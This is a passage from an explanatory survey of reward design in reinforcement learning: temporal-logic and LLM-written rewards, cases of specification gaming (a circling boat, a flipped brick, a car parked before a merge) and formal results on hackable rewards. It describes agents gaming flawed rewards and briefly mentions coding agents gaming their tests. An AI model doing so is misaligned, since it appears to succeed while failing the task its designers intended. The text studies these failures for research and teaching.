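Designers can also write the task as a formula in temporal logic, using operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until", and let a program turn the formula into a reward. If the formula can only be true or false, the reward is usually sparse. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a version in which formulas take values from 0 to 1. "Eventually" takes the highest value reached so far, and "always" takes the lowest. If cleanliness is the fraction of five dirty patches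 removed, "eventually clean" gives 0.2 after the first patch, 0.4 after the second and 1 after the fifth. The true-or-false version gives nothing until the fifth. In the paper's experiments, the graded rewards did at least as well as the true-or-false ones, did better in some environments, and sometimes beat hand-written rewards.

A reward formula can misstate what the designer wants. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward is the highest level of cleanliness the floor has reached so far. Once the robot has cleaned the floor, it keeps its full reward even if it then empties its bin onto the floor. The formula should also have required the floor to stay clean.

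A correct formula may also give too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a building with nine rooms by way of a middle region, part of which is a trap it can't escape. The paper's program, AutoSpec, uses the agent's failed and successful runs to redraw the region without the trap. Every run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one, so the refinement keeps every requirement the designer wrote down, though it can't add any that she forgot.

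In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) split the reward into two parts. The first rewards the agent's choice of the next subtask and can depend on the previous subtask. The second rewards how the agent carries out the current subtask. They proved that this two-part reward can express strictly more than a single reward for each state and action.

### How practitioners design rewards

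Designers usually write a dense reward as a weighted sum of several terms, as in the earlier example of the walking robot. The weights are often the hard part, because designers must assign numbers to things that people rarely quantify. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark that it is hard to state in dollars the cost of scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

Lee and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that has to push a heavy package to a target. It must walk, balance, make contact and push smoothly, and giving any one of these too much weight in the reward makes the robot worse at the others. If most of the reward is for the package reaching the target, the robot may learn to throw it.

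Self-driving cars need the same kind of trade-off between progress and safety. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues surveyed published reward functions for training such cars. They developed eight simple checks for common mistakes and found flaws in nearly all the reward functions they could test. One check is to calculate how often a car could crash and still score higher than a parked car. For example, if a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points per crash, a car that crashes every 150 kilometres gains a net 50 points over that distance, so it scores higher than the parked car. This comparison reveals a flaw that a designer could miss by judging each number separately.

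Designers generally find the weights by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth and colleagues found in computer experiments that a reward function could be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings, working well with those and worse with others. They then watched reinforcement learning experts design rewards and found signs of the same overfitting. A reward that has passed many rounds of testing may therefore work well partly because of the algorithm used in the tests.

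The experts worked on a small grid world with food in one place and water in another. The agent was meant to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Booth and colleagues found that experts typically judged how good each situation was on its own. This can go wrong because the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time.

Suppose an expert gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent is not hungry, 0.8 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is both hungry and thirsty. These rewards rank the situations sensibly, but they can still lead the agent never to eat. If a ten-step trip between the water and the food includes four steps without hunger, three with hunger alone and three with both hunger and thirst, the trip earns 4 + 2.4 + 0 = 6.4. An agent that stays beside the water for ten steps earns 8. The expert meant drinking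 only as a means of being able to eat, but rewarded it so highly that the agent earns more by staying at the water than by going on to the food.

### Rewards written by language models

Trial and error can be automated. Satinder Singh and colleagues gave the problem a formal statement in 2009, known as the reward design problem. It consists of an environment E, a set of possible reward functions, a learning algorithm L that turns a reward function into a policy, and a score F that measures how well a finished policy does the task. The aim is to find

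R* = argmax F(L(E, R))

which is the reward function R whose trained policy gets the highest score. The formula includes the learning algorithm, so a reward that is best for one algorithm need not be best for another. It also allows the best reward for training to look quite different from the score.

Eureka, a system from 2023, uses a large language model for this search. Given the simulator's code and a description of the task, the model writes several reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a policy on each one and keeps the best reward function. It then prompts the model for improved versions, supplying statistics about each term in that function. A standard search has five rounds of 16 candidates, or 80 training runs. According to Lee and colleagues, Eureka and its direct successor matched or beat rewards written by experts on standard tests of movement and object handling.

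Eureka's weakness is that its model gets only numbers about the robot's behavior. A robot that pushes a package to the target and one that throws it there may produce similar statistics. Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent (RDA) also uses videos. In RDA, GPT-5, a model that can interpret images, splits the instruction into subtasks, analyzes videos of the trained robot attempting them, describes what went wrong, and then revises the reward code.

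In one case, RDA's robot was leaning on the package with its torso, although the instruction called for using its hands. The model rewrote the reward so that forward motion counted only while both hands touched the package. The robot was already getting the package to the target early in the search, but its rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 as the search continued. Eureka's robot was rated 0.28, and one trained on the hand-written reward was rated 0.08.

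Over the 12 tabletop tasks, RDA's robots succeeded 90% of the time, Eureka's 87%, and those trained with hand-written dense rewards 74%. The gap in ratings was much wider on four tasks with a humanoid robot, where RDA averaged 0.70, Eureka 0.47 and hand-written rewards 0.25. But RDA's success rate on these tasks was only 42%, slightly below Eureka's. Another model, GPT-4.1, gave the ratings by comparing videos with the instruction. Unlike Eureka, RDA used much the same kind of judgement to improve its rewards, which gives it an advantage that might shrink if people did the grading.

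A language model may also discard a useful part of the reward when it rewrites the whole program. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping a pool of reward terms. It weights each term partly by the language model's assessment and partly by how closely the term's output followed the agent's performance during training. If a round of changes makes performance worse, the system goes back to the earlier pool.

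With a similar number of training runs, MLREF's average score was 25.2% higher than the best competing system's on seven tasks that Liu and colleagues class as locomotion, and 6.6% higher on ten manipulation tasks. But Eureka scored higher than MLREF on seven of the ten manipulation tasks, mostly by small margins, and MLREF's higher average came from large gains on the other three. MLREF's performance also depended heavily on the language model. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o on three tasks, performance fell to 41% of its original level on average.

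All these systems can correct a poor first draft because they train policies in a simulator and measure the results. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested how good the drafts are without that correction in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*. They chose a known reward function as the target and asked Gemini 3 to write one like it, with or without a description. They then measured how similarly the two functions ranked 500 trajectories, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

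One target was a reward for giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, designed mainly to minimise health risks. Gemini 3 scored 0.16 with no description of the objective, 0.27 with the kind of description a careful person might write, and 0.21 with a very detailed description from a language model that had read the target's code. With only three runs of each and large variation between them, these differences are too small to show that the descriptions helped. But on a simpler target, which rewarded only the average speed of traffic, the detailed description raised the score from 0.67 to 1.00.

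Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got better results by asking the model for comparisons instead of weights. Their method, EARS, uses consensus among language models to choose a few measurable quantities, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. It then generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes, has a labeller pick the better one in each pair, and fits the weights to these choices. With a language model as the labeller and the same two descriptions as before, EARS scored 0.85 and 0.84 on the insulin task. It usually beat direct prompting on the other tasks too, but did worse on one of the traffic tasks. The labels in these tests came from language models or from the target reward, so the tests don't show whether people can judge hypothetical outcomes as reliably, especially physically impossible ones.

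### Who supplies the score?

An automated search needs a score to choose between candidates, and someone has to specify that score. Eureka and MLREF use measures of task performance that the makers of the simulated tasks wrote in advance. RDA uses a model's judgement of videos. Qian and colleagues observe that in much of this research, a person, or an oracle standing in for one, evaluates the trained policy.

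A score is often easier to specify than a reward because it does not have to guide learning, so it can be sparse and slow to produce. In the tabletop experiments, RDA trained four candidates in each of five rounds, with 50 million simulated steps per training run. The reward function had to output a number at every step, a billion in total, which is far too many for a person to rate. The search needed only 20 policies judged, which a person could do by watching videos.

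But the search selects only for what the score measures. If a package task is scored on whether the package arrives, a reward that teaches throwing does as well as one that teaches pushing. Trying more candidates doesn't fix this, and it gives the search more chances to find a policy that scores well in an unwanted way.

This can easily happen with the vacuum robot. Suppose the designer scores each policy by whether the floor is clean at the end of an episode. A robot that spends the episode tipping out its bin and cleaning up again gets the maximum score if the episode ends after a clean-up. Scoring the average amount of dirt over the whole episode would reveal the problem. A judge who watched the videos would also notice it, if the behaviour appeared in them. Lee and colleagues rated each finished policy on five videos. A fault that occurs in one run out of 50 would be missing from all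 five about 90% of the time.

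## What do agents do when the reward is wrong?

An agent trained on a faulty reward may still do the intended task if nothing it tries exposes the fault. But sometimes the agent learns a different behaviour that earns more reward. Researchers have collected dozens of such cases, and experiments with deliberately faulty rewards show some of the conditions that produce them.

### A boat race without a finish

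In the video game CoastRunners, boats race around a course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company's researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they used it as the reward and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

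The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the course, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

Because the targets reappear, a boat can score indefinitely in one place. If the full course had 50 targets, 17 laps of the lagoon would hit more than that. If each target counted only once, the boat would have to keep moving along the course to keep scoring, so the score would track progress. The vacuum robot that tips out its bin exploits the same kind of flaw, since its reward also counts events that the agent can repeat.

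Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat the targets as badly designed reward shaping in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind survey of such failures. Potential-based shaping would have removed the incentive to circle, but the agent would still have needed a reward for finishing, which the score did not directly provide. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's episodes might have prevented the circling.

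### A brick turned upside down

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. They used an extended version of DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which, like deep Q-learning, learns a Q-function from a replay buffer. Each action is a set of nine joint speeds, and the program cannot check every possible set to find the one with the highest Q-value, so a second network learns to output a good action.

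When the only reward was 1 for a finished stack, the arm never learned the full task from its normal starting positions, so Popov and colleagues added smaller rewards for intermediate stages. In the published version, the arm earns 0.125 per step when its fingers are around the brick's position, 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 when the brick is stacked. The height requirement is a proxy for grasping, on the assumption that the brick can only be that high if the arm is holding it.

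While they were designing these rewards, the program at one stage measured the brick's height from the wrong reference point, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues identify this point as the brick's underside. An upright brick has to be lifted to raise its underside, but turning it over puts the underside a full brick's height above the table while the brick still rests there. Flipping was easier than lifting and stacking, and it earned the reward.

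The two accounts differ on what this reward was for. Popov and colleagues call it a grasping reward, but Krakovna and colleagues say it counted the height of the brick's underside when the arm was not touching the brick, which would make it a test of stacking. Either way, the underside's height indicates the brick's height only while the brick is upright. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller description of success would also require the brick's top to be above its underside, and its underside to line up with the top of the other brick.

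Popov and colleagues had two other failures with their rewards. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the published values, the arm earns 25 over 100 steps of holding the brick and 100 over the same number of steps with the brick stacked. But an arm that is still learning will often let go in the wrong place, losing the grasping reward without gaining the stacking reward. So even a reward that ranks the finished behaviours correctly can leave training stuck on the wrong one.

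The trained arm stacked the brick in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. When Popov and colleagues started practice episodes partway through successful runs, the arm also learned the task without the intermediate rewards, from only the reward for a finished stack.

### A walker that slides

Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Designers typically reward such robots for moving forward and staying up, as with the walking robot described earlier, but not for taking steps. They can usually leave steps out of the reward because a robot on real ground has few other ways to move forward.

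In this case, a bug in the simulator made sliding possible. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics, and note that designers rarely state such assumptions because they never think of them. The same reward might have produced walking in a simulator without the bug, so whether a reward is misspecified depends on the environment as well as the formula. A real traffic-routing system could fail similarly if its designer assumed the software controlling the roads had no security holes.

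### What a list of failures can show

By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming from earlier lists and public contributions. Each loophole looks easy to close once someone has found it. A designer could reward each target in CoastRunners only once, or check which way up the brick is. With so many examples, though, it is harder to believe that designers could have found every loophole in advance.

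It cannot show how often rewards fail. A case appears on the list only if an agent misbehaved, someone noticed and someone thought it worth reporting. Rewards that worked are missing, as are failures that nobody spotted or that seemed too dull to submit. Nobody knows how many training runs the 60 examples came from, so there is no total to divide by. A longer list might mean that agents exploit rewards more often, or only that more people are training agents and reporting what they do. (Newer cases include coding agents that game their tests.)

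Deciding what belongs on the list also takes judgement. Krakovna and colleagues describe a spectrum of unexpected solutions, with the flipped brick at one end and move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo at the other. Move 37 surprised human experts and was pivotal in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective way to separate the two kinds of surprise.

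They also argue that a slightly faulty reward becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. Testing this takes an experiment rather than a collection of anecdotes. The experiment must keep the faulty reward the same, vary the agent and report every result, including the harmless ones.

### Nine faulty rewards in four environments

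In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) defined a true reward for each task in four simulated environments. They trained agents on a proxy that differed from the true reward in a known way, and measured both rewards.

- **Traffic.** The agent sets the acceleration of one or more self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. It observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly in front and behind. One road layout has a slip road joining a highway, and another narrows from four lanes to one.
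- **COVID response.** The agent raises, lowers or keeps the current level of social-distancing rules, which has five stages. The simulated population is modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results but not the true number of infections.
- **Blood glucose.** Every five minutes, the agent chooses an insulin dose for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses.
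- **Riverraid.** The agent flies a plane over a river in an Atari game. It sees the screen and chooses from 18 actions.

Pan and colleagues used only model-free algorithms. They used PPO for traffic and COVID. For glucose, they used SAC (soft actor-critic), which learns a Q-function alongside a policy. For Riverraid, they used IMPALA, which trains a policy on experience from many copies of the game at once.

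"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts the errors in its nine proxies into three types. Misweighting means that the proxy includes the right considerations but weights them wrongly. A city that wants short commutes and low carbon emissions, for example, might penalise hard acceleration too lightly. An ontological error means that the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as measuring congestion by average velocity instead of average commute time. A scope error means that the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or period. A city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

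Pan and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes on each proxy. The table shows whether the true reward fell with larger networks and, if so, whether it fell suddenly.

| Environment | Type of error | How the proxy differs from the true reward | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
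| Traffic | Ontological | Uses velocity instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures velocity only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Misweighting | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ontological | Ignores the political cost of restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Rewards survival without shooting instead of points | No | No |
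| Glucose | Ontological | Uses health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and the fall was sudden for four of those five. Only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four ontological ones. This does not show that wrong weights are generally safer, because there were so few cases and Pan and colleagues chose the error sizes. The five-in-nine rate is also not an estimate of how often real rewards fail, since all nine proxies were built to be faulty.

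### Why larger networks stopped the merging car

The clearest of the sudden changes occurred in the highway merge task, where a self-driving car on a slip road has to join a busy highway. The true reward favours a short average commute, and the proxy favours a high average velocity. The two seem to encourage the same behaviour, because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys.

Smaller networks learned to merge the self-driving car onto the highway, which briefly slowed the cars already there. Larger networks learned to stop the self-driving car before the merge and leave it there. The highway cars did not have to slow down, and because they greatly outnumbered the stopped car, the average velocity rose. But the average commute got longer, because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

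Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the slip road, and each has 2 km to go. If the car on the slip road merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 22 metres per second.

| | Average velocity | Average commute |
|---|---|---|
| The car merges | 20 m/s | 100 seconds |
| The car stops, counting its first 5 minutes of waiting | 20.9 m/s | 101 seconds |
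| The car stops, counting its first 10 minutes of waiting | 20.9 m/s | 116 seconds |

Stopping one car in 20 can lower the average velocity by only 1 metre per second, because a car's velocity cannot drop below zero, and a small gain by the other 19 makes up for the loss. The stopped car's commute time has no upper limit, so the true reward keeps getting worse the longer the car waits.

Pan and colleagues call this kind of sudden change a phase transition. When networks grow past a certain size, the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour, the proxy reward jumps and the true reward drops. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging normally and had little warning of the change. Pan and colleagues therefore also proposed an anomaly-detection task, in which a program has to spot the harmful policies.

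These results come from a small number of trained policies. For the velocity proxy, Pan and colleagues identified 23 policies that were clearly acceptable or clearly problematic, and seven of them were problematic. For the COVID proxy that ignored political cost, they identified 13, and six were problematic. One of the researchers assigned these labels by comparing the policies' true rewards.

The COVID transition also shows that whether a policy counts as a failure depends on the choice of true reward. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, benefiting health and the economy. Its policy counts as a failure only because the true reward includes a penalty for the political damage of imposing restrictions while there are few visible signs of infection. A government willing to accept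 that damage might prefer the larger network's policy.

The glucose case depends on this choice even more. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment, from the point of view of a patient who struggles to afford insulin. Larger networks reduced the health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350, so each visit avoided would pay for about 4,200 extra units. The larger network's treatment still cost more overall, though a patient who could afford it might reasonably call it a success.

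### Other ways to make an agent more capable

A larger network is not always a more capable agent, so Pan and colleagues also varied three other things, each in one environment.

Pan and colleagues trained the agent for longer in Riverraid. The true reward was for staying alive while moving smoothly, and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Both rewards rose at first, but with further training the proxy kept rising and the true reward fell. The table lists this proxy as harmless, and it did no harm when they varied the size of the network, but longer training made it harmful. The number of proxies found to be harmful therefore depends on how long the experimenters train the agent.

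One experiment in the traffic environment varied how finely the agent could control acceleration by rounding its choices to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.5, for example, an intended acceleration of 0.7 becomes 0.5. As the steps got smaller, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell.

Testing more of the population in the COVID environment gave the agent better information. The proxy reward did not clearly change, and the true reward tended to fall slightly.

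Finer control and better information led the agents to policies that scored about the same on the proxy but worse on the true reward. These two tests therefore support the claim that more capable agents can do more harm, but they don't show agents gaining proxy reward at the expense of true reward. The results for network size and training time fit that pattern better.

### High correlation did not prevent harm

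Pan and colleagues checked whether the harmful proxies simply had little relation to the true reward. They ran each policy 30 times and measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards across the runs, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no linear relationship. They did this once before training was 1% complete, and again for the version of the policy with the highest proxy reward.

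In most cases, the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation. It was lower after training but still high, even where the true reward had fallen. Only the velocity proxy in the highway merge had a negative correlation. The strength of the correlation gave some indication of reward hacking, since proxies with very high correlations did not lead to it and the negatively correlated proxy led to the most.

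A policy can do harm even when its proxy and true rewards are highly correlated, because the correlation is measured across runs of that one policy. Suppose a COVID policy always imposes restrictions early and causes the same political damage in every run. The damage lowers the true reward of every run by the same amount, which doesn't affect the correlation. Runs with fewer infections still score better on both rewards, so the correlation stays high. Detecting the harm requires comparing this policy with another one.

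### Where the faulty reward did no harm

Larger networks did no harm with four of the nine proxies. With one of these, used in a version of Riverraid that Pan and colleagues call a "pacifist run", more capable agents also did better on the true reward. This proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised shooting, even though the true reward was the game's score and shooting enemies is one of the main ways to score points.

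Agents with larger networks generally shot less, which the proxy encouraged, but they also steered better. They survived much longer and passed more checkpoints, and the points from these made up for the points lost by shooting less. Skilful flying therefore helped with both rewards. A faulty reward can lead to good results when it depends on the same skill as the true reward and the agent has no easier way to earn the proxy reward.

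Some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued. A plane that isn't moving can't crash, so it earned a high reward for survival without passing any checkpoints. The proxy was harmless for most agents, but it could be exploited through the same kind of simulator fault that let the walking robot slide.

### Later work in the same environments

Pan and colleagues' environments have become a standard test for methods of preventing reward hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained agents on faulty rewards in the traffic, COVID and glucose environments and compared them with a base policy, meaning a reasonable existing way of doing the task. For traffic, the base policy was a common model of how people drive. In all three environments, the agents earned a lower true reward than the base policy. This is stronger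 evidence of harm than a decline in true reward from smaller to larger networks, because using no reinforcement learning would have been better.

Laidlaw and colleagues also found that a reward for average speed and a reward for short commutes were clearly positively correlated when cars drove like people, whereas Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between them in the merge. The results are compatible because the two teams measured different driving. People rarely park on a slip road to keep the highway clear, so data on ordinary driving gives a designer no reason to doubt average speed as a measure of traffic flow.

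Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) report similar failures in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Agents trained on average velocity blocked the slip road, and agents trained without a political cost kept strict lockdowns in place even when infection rates were low. In the glucose environment, the paper swaps the two rewards that Pan and colleagues used, making health risk the true reward and financial cost the proxy. The trained agent saves money at the expense of the patient's health. Each reward is a bad proxy for the other, and the researchers decide which one to call true. In a 2026 test of rewards written by language models, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use two different functions as the true reward in each of the three environments.

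The 2025 paper's main contribution is a way to repair a faulty reward by adding a learned correction. The method compares runs of an agent trained on the faulty reward with runs of an existing policy, and mostly lowers the reward for behaviour judged worse. Agents trained on the repaired rewards beat the existing policy in every environment tested. However, the comparisons came from the known true reward, with some random errors added, not from people.

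Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained agents on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. The true reward stayed the same or improved in the traffic and COVID environments but eventually fell in the glucose environment. This resembles the earlier Riverraid result, in which a reward that worked well for a while failed after more training.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested a precaution against reward hacking in five environments, including traffic and COVID. Their method assumes only that the true reward has a certain correlation with the proxy under an existing policy, and trains the agent to do well under the worst reward consistent with that assumption. It had better worst-case results than an earlier method that keeps the agent close to the existing policy. Like the repair method,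 it is a remedy for faulty rewards, so its success is little evidence of whether harm appears suddenly as networks grow.

Agents have also become better at finding high-scoring policies without larger policy networks. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) uses a large language model instead of PPO to search for policies, and takes its reward functions for traffic, COVID and glucose from Pan and colleagues. The language model needed much less experience than PPO in all three environments. For traffic and glucose, it also found substantially better policies than PPO with the same limit on experience. If the reward were one of the faulty proxies, a more effective search could reach a harmful policy sooner, as the larger networks did in the highway merge.

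## Why can a small error in the reward cause a large failure?

A reward function can be almost right and still lead to a very bad policy. An error in the reward for an action counts every time the agent takes that action, and training determines how often that is. The discounted visit counts introduced earlier make this exact. If F(s, a) is a policy's visit count for action a in state s, its expected return is

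J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where the sum covers every state and action. The table shows the counts for three of the vacuum robot's policies, starting from five dirty patches with a discount of 0.9.

| Dirty patches and action | Proxy reward | True reward | Wait forever | Vacuum, then wait | Vacuum, tip out, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, wait | 0 | −5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, vacuum | 1 | −4 | 0 | 1 | 2.13 |
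| 4, vacuum | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.92 |
| 3, vacuum | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.73 |
| 2, vacuum | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| 1, vacuum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 1.40 |
| 0, wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.90 | 0 |
| 0, tip out | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 1.26 |

Multiplying each proxy reward by its count in the last column and adding the products gives 8.74, the same return as before for the robot that keeps tipping out its bin. Each column of counts adds up to 10, because the step at time t counts for 0.9ᵗ whatever the robot does. Training can't change this total, but it can move visits from one row to another.

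Suppose the reward in one row is too high by 0.5. If a policy has a visit count of 0.02 in that row, its return is too high by 0.01, which a designer would hardly notice, but with a visit count of 10 the return is too high by 5. Training therefore tends to shift visits towards rows where the reward is too high.

The visit counts can also serve as coordinates, making each of the robot's policies a point in a space with 18 dimensions. A reward function is an arrow in the same space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in the arrow's direction. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, called a polytope, and each corner belongs to a policy that never acts at random.

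The polytope has only 12 dimensions because the visits to each of the six states have to match the moves that lead into it. Potential-based shaping changes the reward arrow only in directions perpendicular to the polytope, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

### When do two rewards conflict?

The definition of hackable rewards used earlier comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. In symbols, two reward functions R and R′ are hackable on a set of policies if it contains policies π and π′ such that

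J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π)

If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and an increase in the proxy return can never reduce the true return.

Skalse and colleagues showed that simplifying the true reward, for example by leaving out some of its terms or ignoring fine distinctions, usually does not produce an unhackable proxy. They proved that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on it must rank all of its policies in the same order. A reward function is non-trivial if it gives at least two policies in the set different returns. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it. One example is the set of policies that take every action at least 1% of the time, as an exploring agent might.

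The proof depends on the return being linear in the visit counts. It removes the parts of the two reward arrows that affect all policies equally, scales what remains to length 1, and subtracts the proxy's arrow from the true one. If the arrows differ, a small step in the resulting direction raises the true return and lowers the proxy return by the same amount, so the policies at the two ends of the step are the conflicting pair. An open set always has room for such a step because small changes to a policy's action probabilities can move its visit counts in any direction within the polytope's 12 dimensions. There is no conflict only if both arrows point in the same direction, in which case the two rewards rank every pair of policies the same way.

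The vacuum robot's proxy and true reward agree on all policies that never tip out the bin, but the set of those policies contains no open set, because it fixes one action's probability at exactly zero. The two rewards conflict as soon as tipping out the bin becomes possible. Suppose the robot vacuums all five patches and then tips out its bin with a probability of 1% on each step with a clean floor. Its proxy return rises from 4.10 to 4.31, and its true return falls from −9.05 to −9.80.

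According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the theorem still applies when the agent is limited to the set of all policies within some fixed margin of the best return, or to the set of policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state.

### Choosing from a finite list of policies

The result changes if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. For any true reward, there is then a non-trivial proxy that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair, provided that their visit counts do not all lie on one line. Because the list is finite, the reward arrow can turn slightly without changing the order of the policies' returns. If it keeps turning and stops when two policies first tie, the ranking has changed but no pair has been reversed.

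Of the three policies in the table, the true reward ranks vacuuming and then waiting first, the bin-tipping cycle second and waiting forever last. A proxy reward of 1 for each step spent waiting on a clean floor gives them returns of 5.9, 0 and 0. The proxy ties the last two policies but doesn't reverse the order of any pair, so it is unhackable on this list.

Adding to the list can break the guarantee. Suppose the list also includes a slow robot that vacuums on one step in ten while the floor is dirty and otherwise waits. Its proxy return is higher than the bin-tipper's (0.24 versus 0), but its true return is lower (−40.2 versus −25.6).

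Skalse and colleagues left out the condition about the line, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* added it in 2026 as a minor correction. The simplest case that requires the condition is a list of two policies, since two points always lie on a line. Any non-trivial reward ranks one of the two policies above the other, so two such rewards rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders. The same holds for longer lists whose visit counts lie on a single line, because a linear function can only rise, fall or stay level along it.

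The exception is of limited help to designers. The vacuum robot has 3⁶, or 729, policies that never act at random, so an unhackable simplification exists for that set. But to find it, a designer would need to know a good deal about how the true reward ranks those policies, which is the information the designer lacks. Training also usually passes through policies outside the set, which do act at random.

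### How much harm does a conflict do?

The theorem shows that a conflicting pair of policies exists, but training may never reach either one, and the loss may be tiny. Suppose the two reward arrows are 1 degree apart. A step of length 1 in the direction used in the proof raises one return and lowers the other by less than 0.01. A step of the same length in the direction midway between the arrows raises both by almost 1. These rewards are hackable, but an agent trained on one of them could do very well on the other.

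Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that knowing two rewards are hackable is not enough to tell whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful, let alone catastrophic. Comparing the policy with the best possible one is not enough either, because a suboptimal policy can still be useful. They propose two other reference points.

The baseline value is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. If nobody else cleans the vacuum robot's floor, the baseline is −50. The bin-tipping robot is clearly hacking its reward, but with a true return of −25.6, it is still better than having no robot. If the floor is already clean and the robot starts with a full bin, the baseline is 0 and the same policy has a return of −28.1, so deploying the robot does harm.

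The orthogonal value is the expected true return of a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants. Formally, the states come from the probability distribution with the shortest computer program, chosen independently of the true reward. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

where V⊥ is the orthogonal value and V∅ is the baseline. In a worked example on a 48-by-48 grid, people have already moved the state close to where they want it and continue to improve it. The baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a return of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but only by a small fraction of the distance.

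Marklund and colleagues give an example from the building game Minecraft, in which a player has spent a long time constructing a city. A very short program could fill every block of the world at random, which would destroy the city. This would be a disaster for the player, but a malicious agent could do much worse. If the player has a phobia of spiders, it might make every building look like a spider. The distinction matters because an agent with a faulty reward is usually indifferent to what the designer wants and has no reason to seek the opposite.

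The definition can be used to judge whether a failure is a catastrophe, but it does not predict when a faulty reward will cause one. It only makes sense when the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value, and the argument that a drop from one to the other amounts to a catastrophe in Minecraft is informal. The definition also depends on desirable states being hard to describe. In the vacuum robot's room, "no dirt" is as short a description as any other, so the orthogonal value could be the best possible value.

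### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

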